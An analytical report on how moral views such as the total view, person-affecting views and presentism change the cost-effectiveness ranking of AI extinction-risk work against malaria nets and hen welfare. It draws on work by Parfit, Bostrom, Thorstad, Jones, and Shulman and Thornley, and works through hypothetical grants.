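# How rival moral views change the ranking of AI risk among global causes

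## How causes are compared, and where AI risk usually comes out

A cause ranking orders problems by how much good an extra unit of money or work does on each. Foundations, charity evaluators and private donors make such rankings when they choose between problems such as malaria, factory farming and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Because the ranking depends on the effect of extra resources, an enormous problem can rank low if many people already work on it or nobody knows what would help. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which AI researchers and company heads signed in 2023, puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is a claim about the size of the danger, and it does not address how much an extra dollar could reduce it.

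Most people who compare causes in this way use expected value, which means they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and sum the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives counts for as much as saving ten lives for certain. This method puts a well-tested health programme on the same scale as an effort that is unlikely to succeed, and AI risk usually ranks far ahead because the stakes include everyone who might live later.

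In this report, existential risk means the risk of extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An AI catastrophe means an event caused by advanced AI that kills everyone or permanently removes humanity's control of its future.

### The standard argument

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the argument its classic form in 1984, and *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) starts from it. Parfit compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everybody. Most of the deaths separate the first outcome from the second, but Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was greater, because survivors of a 99% catastrophe can rebuild, while after extinction nobody is ever born again.

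That judgment depends on the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, so adding a happy life is an improvement no matter when that life takes place. Anyone who holds this view and expects the future to be long and mostly good will accept longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future are a key moral priority. Strong longtermists hold that these effects are the most important priority.

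The next step is to count the future lives. Nick Bostrom assumed in 2013 that one billion people would live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, uses several scenarios, which Thorstad compares in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Ten billion lives a century on Earth for 10,000 centuries makes 10¹⁴ lives. The figure is 10²⁷ if people settle the solar system and 10³⁶ if they settle the Milky Way. According to Alexandrie and Eden, Greaves and MacAskill expected around 10²⁴ lives overall.

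Bostrom multiplied a cut in existential risk of one-millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, by 10¹⁶ lives, and got 100 million lives saved in expectation. No present-day programme can match that, even though the cut in risk looks tiny.

Bostrom had applied the same reasoning to speed in an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If a settled galaxy would hold so many good lives, then every year of delay in settling it loses some of them. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction still matters more than speeding up technological progress, because delay loses a small fraction of the future and extinction loses all of it. Alexandrie and Eden cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. On that figure, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000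 is worth as much as starting 50,000 years sooner.

### Three example grants

Suppose a donor can make any one of three grants of $100 million. The figures are hypothetical round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

The AI grant pays for safety work that lowers the chance of human extinction from AI by 1 in 100,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves an expected 82,000 lives. In a pessimistic variant, the reduction in risk is a tenth as large. The net grant buys malaria nets and saves 20,000 lives at $5,000 each. The hen grant pays for campaigns against battery cages and spares hens a total of 1 billion years in them.

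| Grant ($100 million each) | Stipulated effect | Expected lives saved among people alive today | Expected lives with 100 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Chance of extinction falls by 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | 1 billion |
| AI safety, pessimistic | Chance of extinction falls by 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,200 | 100 million |
| Malaria nets | 20,000 deaths averted | 20,000 | 20,000, if the effect on later population fades |
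| Hen welfare | 1 billion hen-years out of cages | None | None |

On the total view, the last column determines the ranking. The AI grant costs ten cents per expected life and the net grant costs $5,000, so the AI grant wins by 50,000 to 1. The pessimistic variant still wins by 5,000 to 1. The hen grant does not count in this comparison because the unit is a human life.

The cost of saving a life with nets is the firmest of the inputs, since it matches the estimate of around $5,000 that GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, published in 2022. The hen grant works out at ten hen-years per dollar, which is cautious. Saulius Šimčikas, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated in 2019 that corporate campaigns affect between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar. The figure of 100 trillion comes from the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, in which nobody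 leaves Earth.

The effect of the AI money is the uncertain input, because nobody can rerun the century without the grant and compare. Greaves and MacAskill guessed, conservatively in their view, that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would cut the risk by at least 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The AI grant achieves that for a tenth of the money, and its pessimistic variant matches their rate. Their estimate for preventing engineered pandemics is much lower. Alexandrie and Eden quote it as 200 million expected lives per $100, with 10²⁴ lives at stake, which means that $100 million cuts the risk by only about one in five billion. With 100 trillion lives at stake, that cut saves 20,000 expected lives, exactly what the nets achieve. So for a future confined to Earth, the huge lead of AI over nets depends on a guess about how much good AI safety money does, and that guess is thousands of times more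 favourable than the one for pandemics.

### How likely experts think an AI catastrophe is

The sums above don't include the probability of catastrophe because they treat the AI grant's effect as an absolute cut in risk. But the probability does affect how believable that cut is. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the grant removes one ten-thousandth of the danger. If the chance is 0.1%, it removes one hundredth, which is a lot to expect from $100 million.

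The newest large survey is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. AI Impacts published it in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10% and their mean 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. The median in the 2023 survey was 5%.

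The figure of 10% is easy to misuse. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a Washington State public affairs programme, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the median view as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The question also covered a future in which people survive without power over their fate, so the chance of extinction alone must be lower, though the size of the difference is not clear from the answer. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that apparently unimportant changes in phrasing shift the answers, which is why the group asks several versions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, written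 about the 2023 round, goes further and argues that the framing of the question inflated the danger.

Individual estimates also vary widely around the agreed median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 2023 answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Estimates from superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, differ from those of domain experts by a factor of about ten. Kauk also put the same question to 241 language models. Their answers clustered tightly around 10%, but he thinks they probably echo the published polls, so they add little evidence.

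Individual estimates scatter in the same way:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gives 10%, potentially within a decade, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).
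- Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the fear of an AI takeover overblown.
- Among 50 researchers and experts whom the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled, three mathematics professors put the risk before 2050 at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports.

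None of these estimates is a measured frequency, but on the total view the ranking hardly depends on which one is right. Suppose the grant removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, whatever its size. Even if the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1%, the grant saves 10 million expected lives, 500 times as many as the nets.

### Two challenges that leave the ethics alone

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the calculations. His first objection is that Bostrom's "tiny" cut in extinction risk is far larger than it looks, because the risk recurs every century. If the chance of extinction in each century is r, the chance of extinction at some point over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, and Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is a cut in that cumulative figure over ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, humanity needs a risk below about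 two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, so the risk per century would have to fall by a factor of around 100,000, and most of that reduction would have to happen in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

The second complaint is that saving humanity from one danger leaves it exposed to others, both in this century and in later ones. If there are 10 billion lives per century and a constant extinction risk r per century, the expected number of future lives is about 10 billion × (1 − r)/r. At a 20% risk, that is 40 billion, compared with Greaves and MacAskill's 100 trillion. At 1%, it is about a trillion.

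An action that lowers only this century's risk, by an amount f, adds 10 billion × f/r lives. With r at 20%, the AI grant saves 500,000 expected lives, down from a billion, and the pessimistic variant saves 50,000. These are still 25 times and 2.5 times as many as the nets save, but a better estimate of the grant's effect could eliminate margins of this size.

Thorstad stresses an odd consequence of the formula, which is that the higher the risk in every century, the less it is worth to survive this one. Someone who thinks the risk is very high today can assign astronomical value to reducing it only if they also think it will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad and others call this view the Time of Perils hypothesis.

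His third complaint is that Greaves and MacAskill estimate future population from how many people a planet could hold, rather than from how many children people will have, as demographers do. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. On that projection, the AI grant would save 200,000 to 300,000 future lives in expectation. The pessimistic variant would save 20,000 to 30,000, roughly level with the nets.

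Space settlement gives the larger numbers less support if it happens slowly. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, people spread between the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on survival beats spending on global health as long as extinction risk stays under about 1.3% per century. Thorstad reworks the model so that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, and the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

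The obvious reply is that nobody knows r or the birth rate in the year 5000, so expected value requires averaging over the possibilities. If we assign a 1% chance to a safe future with 100 trillion people, and count no lives from any other future, the AI grant's expected value returns to 10 million lives. I find this arithmetic hard to fault, but the case for the grant now depends almost entirely on an unlikely scenario with enormous value, and some people distrust that kind of reasoning on principle.

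Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden challenge the other side of the comparison, the "20,000, if the effect fades" in the table. Parfit's argument assumes that populations recover from anything short of extinction. It must then also assume that saving a life from malaria has no effect on the size of the population thousands of years later. Whether that is true depends on why people have children. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources cap the population, numbers recover after a loss. If social norms fix the size of families, they don't, and killing half of humanity would leave the population at half of what it would have been. In the Barro–Becker model, a standard economic model in which parents weigh children against consumption and wages, Alexandrie and Eden's calibration implies that losses above roughly 13% grow over time.

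If population losses can last, population gains can too. Alexandrie and Eden imagine pairing each life saved by nets with about $40,000 of new capital, so that wages and wealth per person stay the same, and so do people's reasons for having children. Saving a life then costs $45,000, so $100 million saves about 2,200 people, or 0.00003% of humanity. If the population stays larger by that proportion across 100 trillion future lives, the gain is about 27 million lives, and the AI grant's lead falls from 50,000-to-1 to about 37-to-1. If family size depends only on social norms, the extra capital is unnecessary, and the net grant alone adds about 240 million future lives, more than the pessimistic estimate for the AI grant.

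Alexandrie and Eden rightly warn against taking such figures literally, since a proportional gain would have to last through a million years of changing technology and family life. But they show that the case for giving extinction special status depends on a theory of fertility as well as on ethics. The Malthusian theory supports that case best but fits modern birth rates worst, although they allow that Malthusian conditions might return.

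### The moral assumptions in the calculation

Even with every number settled, the ranking follows only for someone who accepts the moral assumptions behind it. Each has serious opponents.

1. Creating a happy life is a gain, just as saving one is. People with person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, reject this. Once only the living count, their own interest in having advanced AI sooner counts too.
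2. What matters about the future is whether there is one. The sums contain no term for how good it will be.
3. Happiness and suffering weigh equally, and the suffering of hens weighs nothing.
4. A donor should not mind that the AI grant will almost certainly make no difference.
5. The worst ways the world could turn out deserve no weight beyond their probability.
6. A chance of 1 in 100,000, or far less, counts at face value.
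7. Tiny reductions in risk for billions of people add up, and can outweigh the certain death of a few.
8. It is irrelevant who imposes a risk, who has a duty to rescue whom, and what justice requires. Greaves and MacAskill do also defend longtermism on grounds of duty, but the calculation itself has no place for duties.
9. A benefit counts the same however badly off the person who receives it.
10. The donor is certain enough of all this to stake $100 million on it.

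## Counting only the people alive today

The AI grant comes out 50,000 times ahead of malaria nets because it saves a billion expected lives, but only about 82,000 of those belong to people alive today. The rest belong to people who do not exist yet. On a person-affecting view, it is no loss if they never exist, so disputes about birth rates, space settlement and the dangers of later centuries no longer affect the calculation. It includes only the harm a catastrophe does to the people it kills.

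### Who counts on each view

The simplest person-affecting view, presentism, counts only people who are alive at the moment of choice. It makes the calculations easy, but a presentist has no objection to burying nuclear waste that will leak in 200 years, because nobody it will poison is alive yet.

Necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever we choose. They count only a few more people than presentists do, even though their view seems to include the victims of the leak. This is because most large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed either way.

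Wide person-affecting views avoid this problem by comparing how well off people are in different outcomes, even when they are different people. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child with a serious illness, or wait a few months and have a healthy one. Neither child exists yet, and whether either ever does depends on her choice, so as far as the children go, presentists and necessitarians have no reason to prefer either option. On a wide view she should wait, because a child will be born either way and the healthy one would have a better life. But a wide view still doesn't count adding an extra child as an improvement.

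All three views remove the 100 trillion future people from the AI grant's total. They differ on whether to count people born between now and the catastrophe. If AI killed everyone in 2046, a presentist would count only the deaths of people alive today, while someone with a wide view would count everyone alive in 2046. Someone with a wide view also gives weight to how well future people live, if there are any, and so can credit AI safety work with improving a future that would have happened anyway.

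### The example grants in lives and in years of life

The AI grant's lead over nets falls to about 4 to 1 on the presentist count, and in the pessimistic variant nets lead by more than 2 to 1. The presentist ranking therefore depends on how much $100 million lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

Counting lives also gives a death at 70 the same weight as a death at two. Malaria mostly kills young children, while extinction would kill people of every age. Suppose a child saved by a net lives another 60 years, and people alive today have an average of 40 years left, spread evenly from zero to 80. The nets then save 1.2 million years of life and the AI grant saves 3.3 million, so the AI grant's lead shrinks to less than 3 to 1.

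For a presentist, the date of the catastrophe matters too. If it came in 20 years, some people alive today would already have died of other causes, and the rest would have fewer years to lose. On the same assumption about ages, the average loss falls from 40 years to about 22.

| Grant ($100 million each) | Present lives saved | Years of life saved, if the danger is immediate | Years of life saved, if the danger is 20 years away |
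|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 82,000 | 3.3 million | 1.8 million |
| AI safety, pessimistic | 8,200 | 330,000 | 180,000 |
| Malaria nets | 20,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

If the danger is more than about 32 years away, the nets save more years of life than even the main version of the AI grant. AI timelines therefore matter more to presentists than to longtermists. On a wide view, the date hardly matters, because the people alive in 2046 will also have decades ahead of them.

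The hen grant's value depends even more on the choice of view. A laying hen on a commercial farm rarely lives for two years, so almost all the hens that the campaigns would help have not hatched yet. A strict presentist who cares about animals would have to assign the grant almost no value. On a wide view it keeps its full value, since farms will keep a similar number of hens either way and the campaigns would change only how those hens live.

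These sums leave out what people alive today might gain if advanced AI lengthened their lives, which would give them a reason to want it sooner.

### How much risk a billion dollars removes

Estimates of how much AI safety work benefits people alive today differ mainly in the assumed reduction in extinction risk per dollar. The table shows the cost per life saved for several possible values of that reduction, given a world population of 8.2 billion.

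| Cut in extinction risk per $1 billion | Expected present lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,200 | $122,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (the pessimistic AI grant) | 82,000 | $12,200 |
| 1 in 41,000 (level with nets) | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (the AI grant) | 820,000 | $1,220 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 2.7 million | $366 |

The top row is based on the cautious assumptions that the risk of extinction from all causes this century is 1%, spread evenly over the years, and that $1 billion removes a hundredth of one year's risk. If each person saved gains 40 years, a year of life costs about $3,000. Health economists would call this a bargain in a rich country, since a common American benchmark for medical treatment is $50,000 per year of healthy life. But it is far more than the roughly $83 that a year of life costs with nets.

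The bottom row uses more hopeful assumptions that are just as respectable. If AI poses a 10% risk and $3 billion removes a hundredth of that risk, saving a life costs $366, which makes AI safety almost 14 times as cost-effective as nets. The two rows differ by a factor of more than 300, and none of that difference comes from moral assumptions.

Rethink Priorities (2023) built a more careful model of what it called the common-sense case for reducing existential risk. The model gives equal weight to everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years and none to anyone later. It therefore counts more people than presentism does, including the unborn grandchildren of people alive today. Rethink Priorities then modeled twelve hypothetical $100 million projects, assigning each a chance of doing nothing, a chance of making things worse, and a range for how much risk it removes if it works.

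Rethink Priorities measured the results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Nets avert 19.1 DALYs per $1,000. The weakest of the twelve projects, which has an 80% chance of achieving nothing, averts 13. A project that removes 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk per $1 billion averts 88 DALYs per $1,000, and one that removes 1.5 averts 200. The example AI grant removes one basis point per $1 billion, so it averts roughly five to ten times as many DALYs per dollar as nets. The pessimistic variant removes a tenth of a basis point, less than the weakest project, so it falls behind nets.

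Rethink Priorities did not consider gaps smaller than tenfold meaningful, because the inputs are so rough. By that standard, nets and the example AI grant are about equally good. The projects that beat nets by more than 100 to 1 all remove at least 50 basis points per $1 billion, a rate Rethink Priorities considered implausible.

The model can also be applied to cage-free campaigns for hens, but the result depends on the hen's welfare range, which Rethink Priorities uses to measure how good or bad an animal's experiences can get compared with a human's. With a mean range of 0.29 for hens, assuming they are sentient, the campaigns avert the equivalent of 1,132 DALYs per $1,000, well ahead of both nets and a project like the AI grant. With a range of 0.01 to 0.04, they avert 73, which is still more than nets but slightly less than the AI grant.

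### What Jones thinks a country should spend

Economists have reached much stronger conclusions while counting only living people. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts from the American response to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so a comparable sacrifice might make sense.

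Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. If s is the share that goes to reducing risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious figure. He sets the risk at 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, around 180 times the average American's annual consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so even with cautious inputs the country should spend almost 2% of its income on the problem.

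The full model assumes diminishing returns to spending. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The catastrophe, if it happens, comes after ten years. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Most of the increase from 1.8% comes from effectiveness, which is 0.275 at the optimum rather than 0.01.

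Jones changed the inputs one at a time. The best share of GDP to spend falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. He then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs.

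In 33.1% of the runs, however, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when even the first dollar buys safety worth less than a dollar. Jones's approximate test multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to remove that risk, measured in years of income. If the product is below one, the country should spend nothing. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or to 0.6 if the spending is five times less effective.

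The larger percentages are hard to reconcile with the draft's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. It removes a third of a percentage point of risk, and Jones values the life left after those ten years at about 120 years of consumption, so the benefit is worth only about 0.4 years of income, a quarter of the cost. The mismatch probably arises because the model compares ten years of safety spending with one year of lost consumption. If the loss counts in all ten years, the product in Jones's test falls from 3 to 0.3 and the best baseline spending is zero. The same correction reduces the rough answer from 1.8% of income a year to 0.18%, which is still about $56 billion a year for the United States.

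These detailed figures come from the March 2025 draft. The abstract of the published version, Jones's chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), keeps the broader claims that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios and that 5% could be. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, repeats the mean of just over 8% and the finding that optimal spending was zero in about a third of the simulations.

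The economist Danial Lashkari questions the framework in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, asking whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. On a person-affecting view they are the same, so this doubt matters more to people who think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths. Lashkari also raises an objection that applies on any moral view. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect the pace of AI development, so a country may not be able to choose its safety spending separately from that pace.

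In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compares Jones's recommendations with what governments spend on asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her rough estimate, $3 billion of American spending cut the chance that an asteroid would destroy the country over ten years by about 1 in 80,000. This implies that the government valued an American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark. Chevalier suggests that voters may struggle to judge very small probabilities, or may really think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths. Countries also have an incentive to let others pay, because a country that prevents extinction protects everyone else for free.

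### What Shulman and Thornley think governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), Shulman and Thornley apply standard cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so their argument covers disasters that fall short of extinction.

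Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe within a hundred years, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

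Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, nuclear arms agreements and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting for ten years at 7% a year, the highest rate the US government uses, reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting future generations.

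Shulman and Thornley deliberately choose inputs that weaken their case, except for the most important one, the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They support it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our evidence about our own, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is plausible, but they give no measurement or model to support it. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than 20 times the costs, with a life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate.

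Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving future generations out. A government that treated the absence of future people as an overwhelming loss would have to impose heavy taxes and restrictions on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject such a policy. They argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that longtermists should therefore campaign for it.

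### Why a donor can reach a different answer

Jones asks whether spending on catastrophic risk is worth more to Americans than it costs them, as do Shulman and Thornley. A donor comparing causes asks whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. If an American life is valued at $10 million, a safety programme can pass Jones's test while costing 2,000 times as much per life saved as malaria nets, which save a life for about $5,000. Nets are that cheap because they protect people whose governments and families cannot afford them. An American agency that spends taxes on protecting its citizens usually can't buy nets for people abroad, but a private donor can.

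Counting lives in every country lowers the cost per life saved by Shulman and Thornley's package, but nets still save lives for less. If the package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a catastrophe kills 5 billion people, it saves 5 million lives worldwide at up to $80,000 each. At their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, a life costs up to $16,000. Even if the catastrophe killed all 8.2 billion people alive today, the cost at that estimate would be about $9,800 per life, nearly twice the cost of saving a life with nets.

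That average may understate the value of AI safety spending, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. To match the nets at $5,000 per life, this $10 billion would have to save 2 million people, which means cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion by 0.04 percentage points. That is 8% of the total reduction Shulman and Thornley think most likely, for a fortieth of the money. AI also makes up more than half of the total risk in the estimates they use, so a presentist donor could reasonably believe that the AI spending saves at least as many lives per dollar as the nets.

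## When present people's interests favour building advanced AI sooner

Advanced AI could kill everyone alive today, but it could also cure most of the diseases that will otherwise kill them. If it might add centuries to people's lives, presentists have far more reason to care how it turns out. They also have a reason to oppose delay, because people alive today have only a few decades left, and anyone who dies during the wait gets none of the extra years. That reason carries little weight on the total view, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*.

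In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence would be best for existing people. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and superintelligence would do it far better. Opponents often liken building such systems to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation on a heart patient who will otherwise die of his disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so not building superintelligence has a downside too.

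The calculations leave out future generations and what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and the moral status of digital minds. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online for discussion warns at the start that such omissions matter in deciding which date is best all things considered.

### Launching now or never

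In the simplest model, the world launches superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people alive today have about 40 more years on average, roughly the difference between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes, rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years or so. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

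(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The general version allows for the quality of life as well as its length:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%. If medicine added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, it would fall to 33%. So the 97% figure depends mainly on the assumption that medicine would nearly eliminate ageing. It also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and people who prefer the first might still do better to wait for a safer launch.

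### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets the world wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe at launch is p, and research shrinks it at a yearly rate r. His formula for the best date amounts to a simple rule, which is to keep waiting as long as

r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

Another year of research before launch benefits a person alive today if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the chance that they die that year and miss a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small credit for the extra year of ordinary life. Bostrom sets m₀, the annual chance of death, at 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about 5 percentage points, while the loss from waiting is only about 1 point, and the best wait is 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20%, the gain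 and loss are nearly equal and the best wait is eight months.

Fast progress in reducing the risk shortens the wait before launch because the risk soon becomes small. Very slow progress usually shortens it too, because waiting reduces the risk only a little. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even at a 50% risk.

Bostrom then adds refinements one at a time. The waits in the table below are his and assume a risk that falls by a tenth each year. The thresholds of 44%, 72% and 61% follow from his formulas.

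| Assumptions about life after a successful launch | Launching now beats never if the risk is below | Best wait if the risk is 20% | Best wait if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, with equal weight for each | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, and each added year matters less than the one before | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

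At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 immediate years, and 40 years are worth about 18. This discounting alone cuts the threshold from 97% to 44%.

The last row accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom borrows a typical figure from health economics, on which the value of a life grows with its length to the power 0.74. Someone with those preferences would still accept a 40% risk of death for a chance to double their remaining years. Someone who would refuse unless the risk were below 10% has an exponent of about 0.15, and for them the 61% threshold falls to 18%. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion leaves the overall picture much the same, but he only tried exponents between 0.65 and 0.85.

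The assumed death rate is a bigger problem. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year because people have 40 years left on average, but most deaths come in old age. About 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. So in the first few years, waiting leads to less than a third of the deaths the model assumes. With the lower death rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the model's rule is to launch when the risk reaches about 6%, instead of 19%. A world that starts at 20% should then wait roughly a decade instead of eight months. These figures are approximate because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but they make launching much less urgent in the middle of Bostrom's range.

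### Pausing after AGI arrives

These models assume that safety research proceeds at a constant pace. But Bostrom expects researchers to learn much more once they have an actual AGI to study and can use it to help them, and then to slow down as they run out of easy problems. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5% a year for the ten years before AGI arrives. It then falls at 70% a year for just under four months, at 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. A 1.3-year pause starting when AGI arrives removes almost half of the remaining risk, while the same amount of time before AGI removes about 6%.

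The best pause in this scenario is just under four months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If the world could also choose when AGI arrives, at either level of risk it should build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on invented rates of progress and the same high death rate as before.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to covert programmes or less careful countries, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI leaps ahead when it ends. He worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when competitors catch up.

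### Weighing extinction against economic growth

Charles Jones first studied the trade-off between AI's benefits and extinction risk with higher income as the main benefit. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks when society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Like his later work on safety spending, it counts only the living. Houlden (2024), which summarises and extends the paper, explains that society should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the yearly risk of extinction.

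In the United States, a year of life is currently worth about six years of average consumption. This figure rises as people get richer, because extra income adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose by dying. Under the rule, the AI should run until the figure reaches a threshold equal to the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the threshold is ten. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, the rule then allows 40 years of AI and a total extinction risk of 33%. If wellbeing levels off towards a ceiling, it may allow only four and a half years and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold is five, which the figure already exceeds, so society should never switch the AI on.

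The tolerable risk rises sharply if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does. The case for taking a large gamble therefore depends mostly on medical advances. Jones's fuller model gives weight to future generations, so it isn't strictly presentist.

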